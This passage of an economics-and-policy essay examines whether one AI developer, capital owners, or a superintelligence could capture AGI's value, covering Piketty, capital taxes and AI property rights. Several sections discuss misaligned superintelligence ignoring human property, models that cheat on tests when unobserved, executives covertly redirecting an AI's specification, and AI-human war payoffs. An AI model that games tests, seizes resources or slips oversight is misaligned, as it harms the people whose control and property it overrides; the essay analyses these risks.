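In this model, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if computing stays the same, but ten times as fast if computing also grows tenfold. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would buy more computing for their experiments, and that AI itself then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's confidence that growth in *training* computing was not the cause, since experiments use chips separately from training.

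This disagreement affects whether one developer could capture AGI's value. If AI labour alone were enough, a leader could pull ahead privately with chips it already had, but if experiments need ever more chips, it has to keep outbidding its rivals in public. An early stock of chips doesn't help for long, either. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. On that trend, a company that owned half of the world's capacity nine months ago and bought nothing since would own about a quarter today.

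Chips also give governments leverage over the leading developer. According to the same newsletter, 72 percent of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. An American company that set out to overpower everyone would need its own government to help or at least not intervene. If the government helped, it might capture AGI's future value itself.

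METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also contains a clue about whether the lead could widen. It explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't and could use. This is a normal belief for a company, but Nordhaus's 20 percent a year depends on such secrets getting out.

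### Signs to watch

No single reading would settle whether capture is becoming more likely, since a company can lead on one measure and trail on the next.

| What to watch | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | It grows through several rounds of releases | First place keeps changing hands |
| Lag of open-weight models | It lengthens, above all in cybersecurity | It stays at a few months |
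| The best models | Their developer keeps them in-house for longer | Customers can use them soon after training |
| Price of a given level of ability | It holds steady while running costs fall | It falls along with running costs |
| Speed-up from AI | One developer gets it and its rivals don't | Rivals speed up at about the same time |
| Computing power | One company's share rises year after year | New capacity goes to several companies |
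| Governments | They license a single developer or let the leaders merge | They protect rivals' access to chips and customers |

The table omits revenue because it could mislead. A leading developer that had decided to use its best AI itself might sell less of it just as capture became more likely. Withheld models should be an earlier sign, provided someone outside the company can see that they are being withheld.

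Outsiders may still learn too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 113 days later, which is longer than Raschka's 93-day gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one.

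## Judging whether it would pass to the owners of capital

If competition stops any single developer from capturing AGI's value, most of the gains should go to customers through lower prices, as Nordhaus found for past innovations. But lower prices help only people who have money to spend. Most people get their money from wages, and if machines could do every job, most income would go to whoever owned the machines. A small class of owners could then end up with nearly everything, even if no single company dominated.

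In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that full automation would lead to the value of AGI passing to the owners of capital. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

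### Why accumulation has corrected itself so far

Piketty's argument depends on the gap between r, the rate of return on capital, and g, the growth rate of the economy. In the version that economists debate in Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy*, r is higher than g, so the wealth of owners who save their returns grows faster than the economy. The rich also save more of their income and get better returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. He attributed this to better money managers and a wider choice of investments.

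None of this makes incomes much more unequal unless capital brings in a large part of all income. The capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers, has historically been between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries. When owners accumulate more capital, their share can rise or fall. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, the rent on each one falls and workers' wages rise. If the rent falls faster than the number of hammers grows, the hammer owners' share of income shrinks.

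Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily firms can replace workers with capital. In the standard formula,

capital income / wages ∝ (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ).

More capital lowers the capital share if σ is below 1 (capital and labour are complements) and raises it if σ is above 1 (they are substitutes). The table starts from a capital share of 40 percent.

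| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.6 | If σ = 1.25 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 times as much | 30% | 43% | 49% |
| 100 times | 3% | 63% | 87% |
| 1 million times | under 0.01% | 91% | 99.9% |

Piketty said that, within the standard model, only an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) "somewhat bigger than 1" could explain the rising capital share he saw, according to Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*. He doubted that this explained the rise in recent decades, but thought robots might make substitution easier in future. Most of the evidence suggests a lower σ. Hassett's *Piketty's Capital in the 21st Century* puts the typical estimate near 0.6, and Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

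They add two arguments from history. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. By contrast, in an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equally capable robots, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Second, if capital had been able to grow without labour, each new technology should have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

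### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages might be high.

The correction would then stop working. Extra hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, but a robot factory that needs no workers can keep making robots as useful as the last ones. Suppose one robot does the work of one person and earns the same. With one robot per worker, robot owners get half of all income, and with 99 per worker they get 99 percent. The number of workers barely changes while the number of robots keeps growing, so capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

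Inequality then depends on who owns the capital. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If 5 percent of people split all the income equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 0.95.

| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
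| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US holdings of publicly traded shares | 0.9 or more |
| Income after full automation, in Trammell and Patel's example | 0.95 |

If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise only to about 0.75, the same as the figure for wealth. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. Shares in companies would gain the most value. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the bottom half own 1 percent.

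Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and private companies now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Trammell and Patel attribute this growth to the increasing importance of secret technology, which small investors can't assess and companies don't want to publish. They offer 0.95 as a plausible level, but they didn't calculate it, so it is only a rough estimate.

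Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and make better use of underemployed workers. Natural resources wouldn't make up for the loss, since they bring in only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half of South Africa's. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, sees an early version of this threat to India and the Philippines, which export services that AI could provide cheaply.

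### Frozen ranks and widening gaps

People use "permanent underclass" for two different forecasts. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, by Scott Alexander, examines one in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so today's wealth rankings stay fixed. Trammell and Patel's forecast is worse, because they expect some fortunes to keep growing faster than others.

Small differences are enough. Take two equal fortunes, one growing at 10 percent a year and the other at 9 percent:

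- After 100 years, the ratio is (1.10 / 1.09)^100 ≈ 2.5.
- After 500 years, it is (1.10 / 1.09)^500 ≈ 96, so the faster fortune makes up 99 percent of the two combined.

Between two equally good investors, the one who reinvests more will grow richer faster. If both earn 10 percent a year, an owner who reinvests everything gains on one who spends a tenth of the return. This difference in saving matters far more when returns are high. If both start with the same wealth and earn 100 percent a year, the owner who spends nothing is about 169 times as rich as the other after a century.

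In the long run, then, nearly everything would go to people who start rich, save almost all their wealth, take enough risk to grow it without going bankrupt, and stop their heirs from spending it. When Trammell and Patel published the essay, Patel summarized it by saying that the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" would control the galaxies.

Alexander finds even the milder forecast doubtful. He thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would tax fortunes heavily enough to level them, because voters who tolerate billionaires now may not tolerate billionaires who are immortal and don't work. He also suggests that age could come to matter more than class. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a person born centuries later would start with $50,000. Most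 of today's poor would then be far richer than people born later, provided they had income to save when returns were highest.

### Taxing capital everywhere at once

Like Piketty, Trammell and Patel propose a global and highly progressive tax on capital. It has to fall on capital because there would be little other income to tax. Where large investors earn higher returns, it also has to be progressive, because a flat tax would only slow the concentration of wealth. Taxes on land and minerals would do less damage, but they can't raise more than those resources earn, which again is about 5 percent of income.

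The first cost is slower growth. In an economy that runs on capital alone,

growth rate = s × A − δ,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose A is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. If people reinvest 80 percent of output, the economy grows by 30 percent a year, and if a tax leads them to reinvest only 60 percent, it grows by 20 percent. After 20 years it is 190 times its original size without the tax and 38 times with it. The tax would therefore cost four fifths of what the economy could have produced by then. Someone with an average holding would be worse off, while someone who would otherwise have nothing should still want the tax.

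The second problem is that capital would leave. Machines wear out, so an owner can move a fortune by building the replacements somewhere else. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal holdings in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, but at 100 percent this takes no more than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled local workers, so they could be built almost anywhere, including in international waters or in space.

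That is why the tax has to be global, and why it would be hard to maintain. Today's tax havens are small, and larger countries can pressure them. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. In a fully automated economy, the haven that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow every country that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel's best hope, which they call "tenuous", is that AI will make it easier to monitor cheating and make credible threats.

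*Thomas Piketty think-tank unveils a global wealth shake-up plan* (Stoddard, 2026) reports that Piketty's World Inequality Lab called in June for taxes aimed at billionaires. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that a tax designed for today's economy could backfire. He points out that people can escape a capital tax without moving anything abroad by saving less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lowers their wages. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax reduces the amount of capital.

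This is a good reason not to introduce the tax too early, but a much weaker reason to reject it once wages are a small part of income, because there would be little wage income left for the tax to reduce. The law could, for example, set low rates that rise automatically with capital's share of income.

### Whether the capital share would really approach 1

Albrecht also doubts the forecast itself. Capital's share of income can rise from 30 to 70 percent and then stop. For it to approach 100 percent while people still earn something, capital must keep accumulating forever, and the return on new machines must always cover depreciation plus the return savers want for waiting. Rapid progress makes old machines obsolete, so he suggests adding 30 percent for depreciation to 3 percent for waiting, and asks whether new machines would earn more than 33 percent a year no matter how many already existed.

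He may be right about the endpoint, but extreme inequality doesn't require it. If everyone earned the same wage, the Gini coefficient for income would equal capital's share of income multiplied by the Gini coefficient for capital. If that share were 70 percent and capital were as unevenly spread as American shareholdings, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.9, the result would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, equal to South Africa's record.

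Other economists expect human work to stay valuable because some part of the economy will always be short of it. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which the scarcest task limits total output, so automating the other tasks raises output less than one might expect. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Ben Jones argues that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can clear. Such bottlenecks could delay the outcome Trammell and Patel describe for a long time, but they can't refute the argument, because Trammell and Patel define full automation as the point at which no such task remains.

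People might still prefer some things because a human makes them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how even a mild preference of this kind could rescue wages. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. Hold L at 1 and let K grow. When K is 1, the person spends 9 percent of their budget on human services. When K is 5 they spend 52 percent, and when K is 10 they spend 99 percent, because by then another machine-made good adds almost nothing.

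Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts and spend everything else on singers, but people went on to invent cars and telephones. Machines that can invent would keep adding things worth buying, so the ceiling of ten would keep rising. Human services also take up time that people could spend on something better. Americans now spend 1.1 percent of national output on arts, entertainment and recreation, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent.

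Ordinary jobs may be a better example than concert performers. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel in June 2026 that many of them could survive because people want a human to do part of the work. A clinic might automate everything except the doctor who explains the diagnosis and comforts the patient. In one of Imas's experiments, people bidding real money offered much more for a one-off art print if a person had made it. The premium shrank when there were 500 copies, which suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. Imas wouldn't forecast from this, because nobody has collected data on how much people would pay to keep a human involved across the economy.

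Trammell's argument from new inventions seems stronger, but it depends on a guess about what people will want. Even if that guess is wrong, the money might go to a few celebrities, which would help the typical worker very little.

### Whether small savers could keep up

Trammell has become less worried about private companies. He told Patel in June that, leaving out tiny companies, privately held ones make up well under 20 percent of the value of American companies, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. He expects AI to make it cheaper for companies to meet disclosure rules, which would open more of them to ordinary investors. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander adds that anyone can already buy shares in Google, or own part of OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly through Microsoft and Amazon.

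If small savers could buy everything that large ones can, the gaps would widen more slowly. But the 42 percent of Americans who owned no shares in 2022 would gain nothing from wider access to the stock market. They would need somebody to give them shares, perhaps through a public fund that holds shares for everyone.

### Whether great fortunes would still break up

Historically, rich families have lost their fortunes by dividing them, squandering them or giving them away. Imas expects this to continue, since people who have enough money tend to want admiration and build libraries. Patel answers that they do this because they are going to die. Someone who expected to live for a very long time would have less reason to give their wealth away.

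Trammell and Patel also expect owners to get better at controlling their heirs by using trusts that pay out slowly and perhaps AI trustees with fixed goals. Leaving a fortune to a charity doesn't necessarily break it up either. American law generally makes a foundation spend 5 percent of its assets a year, but a foundation that earned 30 percent a year and spent 5 would grow about tenfold in a decade.

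Large families are a partial exception. Splitting a fortune among four children in every generation leaves each heir a sixty-fourth of it after three generations, not counting growth. Alexander doubts that this would matter much, because some owners would not split their fortunes. Only a few such owners are needed for most of the wealth to end up with people who never divided it or gave it away.

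### Whether it matters when everyone is rich

Very little redistribution would be enough to prevent poverty. Alexander calculates that $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million if the economy and the stock market grew a hundredfold. People with no savings could then live as well as they do now if charities and governments redistributed 1 percent of all wealth. After millionfold growth, they would need to redistribute only 0.0001 percent. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

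*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who are rushing to get rich before relative wealth becomes fixed, and who might at best end up with a moon 20 percent bigger than everyone else's. Zvi Mowshowitz also sees little wrong with inequality in itself. In *Dos Capital*, he says he would gladly take a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But Patel thinks such differences between the heirs of early investors and everyone else are hard to justify.

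This argument is persuasive about comfort, but less so if more resources give people more years of life, as they might for anyone living off a fixed stock of energy. The forum post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* adds that people still die of poverty in rich countries because they lack medicine or a home. It also warns that people who expect wealth rankings to become permanent when AGI arrives have a strong reason to grab what they can beforehand, and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains.

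Mowshowitz and Alexander both take seriously the danger of the political power that comes with great wealth. Very rich people can buy newspapers, fund campaigns and get laws changed, so they could end the redistribution that everyone else lived on. A 1 percent tax might keep everyone comfortable, but it would do almost nothing to stop a few families from running the government. Anyone proposing a tax should therefore say whether it is meant to prevent poverty or to limit power, since limiting power needs a far heavier tax.

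### What the forecast takes for granted

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it "basic math", but he objects to the premises they leave unstated. Their conclusion also requires that people survive, keep control of their own investments, and go on holding most of the capital, and that governments enforce property claims of any size, which he doubts they would. He expects AIs to earn the best returns, so if the law lets AIs own property, they would end up with nearly all of it while every human owner fell behind.

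Mowshowitz thinks many of the economists who responded to Trammell and Patel's essay also assumed too much. Some assumed without noticing that human workers would still be useful. Others proposed taxing things that only humans buy, such as health care and pleasant homes, which would leave AIs untaxed and speed up their gains. He also criticizes the tax that Trammell and Patel propose. They argue that redistribution would become easier because nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work hard. Mowshowitz replies that robots might work just as hard under a heavy tax, but whoever directs them would give them different work.

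Trammell and Patel explore only what follows if Piketty's model comes true, so these objections are stronger against using their essay as a prediction than against its arithmetic. The objections matter a good deal to anyone drafting a capital tax, because a law that taxed only human owners would miss whatever the AIs owned.

### Reading the figures

American workers' share of income is at a record low. In businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share was below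 half (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*).

This does not prove that Trammell and Patel are right. The decline began in 2001, and the economist Gregory Daco argues in Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the recent gains in productivity also predate AI. Imas mentions research in which the fall disappears once the accounting rules are held constant. Workers' share has also fallen slowly, by about a fifth of a percentage point a year from 1960 to 2026. At that rate, it would take about 280 years to reach zero. Trammell and Patel predict a sharp break from this trend.

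Wage inequality is also a poor guide, because it could fall while ownership became more concentrated. Leigh reports that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15 percent on average, and by about 30 percent for the less experienced and less skilled. Gains like these could narrow the gap between workers while owners took a larger share of total income.

An earlier sign might come from a single industry. Trammell suggests adding up the wages at every stage of a product's supply chain, including those of the people who made the machines. By this measure, capital's share for American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50 percent, even though some of the factories look almost empty. If that share started to climb towards 100 percent for any major product, machines would be making both the product and the machines that produce it with almost no human help.

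## Judging whether ownership claims would survive superintelligence

Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that whoever owns the machines will still own them after superintelligence arrives. But a share is a record that has value only because courts, backed by the police, will enforce it. One can test a claim on AGI's gains by asking who would enforce it against someone who preferred to ignore it, and whether that enforcer would still be stronger than the people and machines it had to restrain.

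### The case that titles would lapse

The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* criticizes people who expect to exchange AI shares for galaxies. It argues that property has always rested on power, and that people who have wealth without power tend to lose it. The Spanish, for example, had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who had aligned a superintelligence to his own wishes would not step down just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

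Suppose first that the superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. It could keep the universe or hand it to humans, who might later replace it with another AI. According to the post, there is no reason to expect it to hand the universe over. It might not even have to break the law, since it could probably persuade people to sign their property away. Having many such AIs wouldn't necessarily help, because they might respect each other's property, as countries do, but not the property of humans.

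An aligned superintelligence could be just as bad for shareholders. If it cared about everyone, it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived. People who had raced to build it to get rich might end up with no more than anyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compares relying on human property titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, describes two stages of wishful thinking. People first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable, and when they give up that belief, they tell themselves the same about their shares in AGI companies.

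The argument from power leaves out the benefits of avoiding conflict. A commenter on the post cites the economists Harold Demsetz and Mancur Olson, who explained property partly by people's wish to avoid fighting over things. Strong groups often leave weak ones alone because they benefit from an orderly system. Even if a superintelligence could win a fight, that wouldn't settle whether it would benefit from such a system.

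### Alexander's reply

In the post's comments, Scott Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. He also accepts that an AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth, but thinks such an AI would be very hard to build. Mainstream alignment research isn't working on it, and companies have no reason to switch to it.

He sees a strong possibility that AI will instead follow the intended spirit of its specification, the document a company publishes to set out how its models should behave. Companies want AI that works like a good remote worker, so they will tell it to serve its users, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company, and defer to a corporate board that can change these instructions in certain circumstances. The government will probably get a place on that board once it understands what AI means for national security.

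Alexander expects superintelligence to arrive soon after AI that behaves like a good remote worker, before anyone replaces these instructions with more ambitious ones. He expects policymakers to then ask their superintelligent advisers how to reach the far future safely, and to get very good advice. New institutions would grow out of the old ones, and money could keep its value. The people in charge would be rich and attached to the present order, and a communist revolution would be as hard to organise as usual.

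He offers this as one scenario among many. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls the futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance. Another commenter on the galaxies post gives a probability of more than 90 percent to outcomes in which a superintelligence ignores property rights, and only 1 or 2 percent to one in which today's shareholders divide the universe. These are guesses, but even people who defend the possibility of owning galaxies don't think it's likely.

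Critics in the thread doubt that AI follows its specification even now, because models still cheat at programming tasks. Alexander replies that no current alignment method works everywhere, but that if we survive, somebody will have found one that does, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't be this one. *On Owning Galaxies* also includes the complaint that OpenAI's specification at the time dealt mostly with how a chatbot should handle requests and gave little guidance for an AI that could take over the world.

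The same document told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. An AI that obeys the law will refuse to steal your shares, but it won't necessarily stop somebody else from stealing them. In Alexander's scenario, preventing theft would still be the state's job.

The state could also change the law. If a legislature voted to tax fortunes at 90 percent, a law-abiding superintelligence would help collect the money. Alexander's scenario therefore preserves the procedures by which people gain and lose property, but nobody is guaranteed to keep any particular amount.

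### Whether a chief executive could redirect the AI

If AI follows its specification, whoever controls the specification has more power than any shareholder. One commenter writes that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with being "King of the Lightcone". The commenter thinks Altman, the thread's example, could gain control of the specification by putting loyal people in key positions, as Stalin did.

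Alexander thinks the plot would be much harder than it sounds. By his account, OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams publicly criticised Altman, quit and founded competitors. A plotter would have to replace the current team with people who were obedient and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world. The plotter would then have to retrain every important model, probably over several months, without anyone alerting the government. OpenAI would also need a decisive lead over all its rivals combined, which it does not have.

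The timing is awkward too. If the plotter waits, the government will be watching the company as closely as it watches foreign rivals. If he moves early, he has to keep a second-rate team loyal for years. Alexander compares the plotter to a hospital chief executive trying to get the hospital to poison the 1 percent of patients he dislikes.

Two of the replies are harder to dismiss. First, a plotter could make the AI obey whatever document carried the company's digital signature, then replace the document at the last moment. Each step would look harmless to the employee who carried it out. Second, the whole company, or at least its leadership, might redirect the AI against everyone else, in which case nobody would need to deceive the staff.

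Alexander mentions a third route, in which the plotter waits until AI does most of the alignment work. He thinks this requires implausible assumptions about who has which permissions. It would need fewer human accomplices, though, and METR's finding that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic makes it more pressing. An outsider can check the permissions by asking how many people must approve a change to the specification, and whether any of them work for somebody else.

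Alexander himself thinks Altman "can't do it alone". Altman would need part of the existing elite, some of whom might be OpenAI's biggest shareholders, and a group that large might keep money for the same reasons people keep it now. Alexander supports this by quoting *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast he helped write. In one of its endings, a committee of officials and executives controls the AI. Anyone with the right investments becomes very rich, but even the richest tycoons remain "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

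This supports Alexander's claim that wealth could survive, but it offers owners little reassurance, because the tycoons keep their fortunes at the committee's discretion. One commenter suggests that the committee might use existing shareholdings as a ready-made rule for dividing the gains. The writer Tomas Bjartur answers that conspirators would more naturally take equal shares, because the engineers who did the work might own little stock and some of the biggest shareholders would be outsiders.

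### Giving AIs something to lose

A different way to protect human property is to let AIs own property too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AIs that can pursue long-term goals should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They base this proposal on human safety and don't claim that AIs deserve these rights.

Under current law, an AI is its maker's property, and the maker may delete it at will. An AI with its own goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and so do the humans who fear it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with hypothetical payoffs.

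| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing left to lose. A treaty against attacking wouldn't help either, because the winner could ignore it and no court would be left to enforce it.

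Courts can enforce small bargains, however, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so both sides do better by staying at peace.

The sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the trades come often enough. If trade brings in v a year forever, and r is the rate at which a party discounts the future, then

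value of peace = v / r.

With r at 5 percent, one trade a year is worth only 3 / 0.05 = 60, even if it continues forever. To beat 5,000, trade must bring in more than 250 a year, which takes at least 84 trades. If the AI also sees a 10 percent chance each year that humans will break the arrangement, r rises to about 15 percent and trade must bring in about 750 a year. A busy economy could easily meet either requirement, but only while humans have something worth buying.

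Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AIs are better than people at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would lose $500 in fees by doing them, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more.

The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need, such as energy, because it would then do better to take over the power stations. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to the whole light cone, since every owner in an expanding universe eventually has to live off a finite stock of energy. The argument also requires that neither side can foresee a last trade. If both knew when human labour would become worthless, each would have a reason to attack just before that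 date, and so to attack before the other did.

### Why AIs might protect owners who don't work

Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* doesn't depend on human labour having any value. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. He points out that the non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would win any war that followed. He thinks they don't do this mainly because everyone else would then wonder whose property would be taken next, and would stop working and investing.

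AIs with savings would also worry about losing them. If they took humans' property because humans were no longer useful, newer AIs could use that precedent to take the older AIs' savings once those AIs became obsolete.

Assadi's main historical example is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The country was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse.

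In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan put several objections to Assadi. Alaskans are so much like other Americans that other Americans can easily imagine being robbed next, but AIs might see a clear difference between themselves and a species that produces nothing. AIs would also gain more from robbery than a human conqueror does, because they could run copies of themselves on the computers they took.

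Filan also asked why, if the reasoning is sound, people don't spare pigs for fear that AIs will treat humans the same way. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about it, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He added that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. But Filan noted that vegetarians are not a majority even among people who work on AI risk, who have thought about it. This is weak evidence that the fear of setting a bad example doesn't restrain people much.

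Assadi names three situations in which the protection would fail:

- One AI becomes so powerful that it needs no one else's cooperation.
- AIs become so good at coordinating that they can do without property.
- AIs agree to respect property that belongs to AIs and no other kind.

He thinks the first is unlikely, because he sees only a 5 to 10 percent chance of an explosion in which AI rapidly improves its own software. He made that estimate around the start of 2026, and the acceleration METR has since measured at Anthropic is a reason to raise it.

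The speed of change matters because the worst expropriations have followed sudden contact between very unequal societies. Assadi's example is Tasmania, where British settlers met people whom the sea had cut off for about 12,000 years. The two groups shared no legal system, and the settlers found no authorities to negotiate with. If AIs join the human economy gradually, through firms that employ both humans and AIs, he expects the AIs to depend on the economy's rules and want to preserve them.

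### If AIs came to own nearly everything

A reader of the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own all the property. A co-author replied that the answer depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. Such an advantage might protect wages, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's worry that AIs would earn the best returns.

Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all wealth and AIs with 1 percent, and that human wealth grows by 20 percent a year and AI wealth by 30 percent. The AIs would catch up after about 57 years. After a century, human wealth would have grown about 83-million-fold, but humans would own only about 3 percent of the total.

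It is less clear whether they would be safe. With only 3 percent left to take, even AIs certain to win a war would end up with less if it destroyed more than about 3 percent of everything. But people with so small a share would have little to fight with and little influence over the law. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or keep their abilities secret, and would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Someone would have to enforce those rules, and over time the AIs would own most of the wealth that could pay for enforcement.

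Anyone who objects to a single group holding nearly everything would have to object to this future too, unless the AIs were as varied as a whole society.

Shareholders in AI companies would be affected much sooner. If an AI could keep its wages, its maker would no longer own everything it produced. Filan wondered why anyone would then pay to build one, and had earlier suggested that such a proposal might secretly be a plan to pause AI development. Assadi replied that companies could train AIs that wanted to hand over their wages, or that the law could give the maker a partial stake.

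Filan is right that a company able to guarantee the first could probably make its AIs safe without giving them property. The partial stake is more practical, but the proposal would then protect property in general by taking away most of what AI investors are counting on. If the stake were 10 percent of the AI's earnings, a share otherwise worth $1,000 might be worth $100.

### What a share would be worth

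The table shows what would happen to someone who owned shares in the company that built superintelligence. The last row covers the same scenario as the third, except that the law also lets AIs hold property.

| Outcome | What the share would be worth | Sign that things are heading this way |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Nothing | Models behave well in tests and cheat when nobody is checking |
| Aligned to a few people | Whatever those people choose to honour | A handful of insiders can change the specification without outsiders knowing |
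| Aligned to law | Its full value after tax, possibly a vast fortune | Outside auditors confirm that training matches the published specification |
| Aligned to the general good | Probably no more than a non-owner receives | Developers train models to put their own moral judgement above their owners' instructions |
| Aligned to law, with property rights for AIs | A small part of a much larger total | Courts start to enforce contracts that AIs make for themselves |

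A profit cap, a pledge to share profits and a public fund that holds shares are also legal claims, so they depend on the same enforcement. They could make the third and fifth outcomes much fairer. Under the second, a poor country with a signed promise of a tenth of the profits would be in the same position as a shareholder with a tenth of the stock, because both would depend on the people in control choosing to pay. A designer who takes that outcome seriously should also bargain for a say in who can change the specification, before superintelligence arrives and while courts can still enforce the agreement.

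## Testing who could be entitled to it

A company might take AGI's future value, and courts might then protect its claim, even if it never had a right to that value. Philosophers disagree about what gives someone such a right, and their theories lead to different answers for the AI system, the income it earns and the cosmic resources it might bring within reach. People build the AI system and customers choose to pay for its work, but nobody made the stars and, leaving aside treaties on outer space, nobody has yet had a chance to claim them.

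### Owning what you have worked on

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), assumed that God gave the Earth to everyone in common, but that each person owns his own labour. Someone who gathers acorns mixes his labour with them, which makes them his property. He doesn't need everyone's permission, because people would starve if they had to wait for it. But he must leave "enough, and as good" for others and take no more than he can use before it spoils.

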